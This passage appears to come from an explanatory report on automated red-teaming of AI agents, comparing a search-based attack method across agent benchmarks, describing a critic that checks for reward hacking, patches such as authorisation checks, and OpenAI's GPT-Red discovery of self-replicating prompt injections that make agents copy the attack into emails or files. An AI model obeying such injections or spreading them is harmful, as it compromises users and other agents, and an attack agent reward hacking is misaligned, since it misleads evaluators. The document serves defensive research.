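The method did best on the first two benchmarks, but on DTap the published attacks worked just as well without any search. When Mao and colleagues replaced their usual research models with Qwen-3.7-Max, the model that generated attacks for the earlier methods, the lead over four of those methods disappeared on AgentHazard and shrank to one percentage point on DTap, but was still about 11 points on AgentDyn. They ran this comparison only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

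Success during the search was a poor predictor of success on held-out tasks. Every ten attempts, a separate critic reviews the collected explanations for problems such as reward hacking and neglected areas. In one setting, removing the critic lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on held-out tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points. Without the critic, the agent still found attacks that worked, but it explained less about why they worked.

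The explanations also suggested repairs that required no retraining, such as having a program check authorisation before a privileged action or check the combined effect of several steps. A set of such patches lowered the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41.1 percentage points, to 36.7% on Claude Code and 33.3% on Codex. Mao and colleagues replayed existing attacks in this test, so an attacker that adapted to the patches might succeed more often.

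### Harms outside the listed goals

GPT-Red can invent new ways to steal data, but nothing directs it to look for harms outside its stated goals. Its untargeted attacks on developers' rules are less constrained, though they still depend on which rules the researchers wrote.

OpenAI's discovery of self-replicating prompt injections shows how much the list matters. These attacks make an agent copy the attack into its own emails or files, where other agents may read it, much as a computer worm spreads between machines. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found them in June 2026 during adversarial training for GPT-5.6, after adding a requirement to GPT-Red's usual kind of goal that the attack also make the model repeat it in an output others could see. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated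 tool calls.

In a self-replicating attack, the attacker can write any text, but the attack spreads only if the attacked model reproduces that text. Although repetition made many of the exact-string results less informative, here it causes the harm. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacker's goals when training future models.
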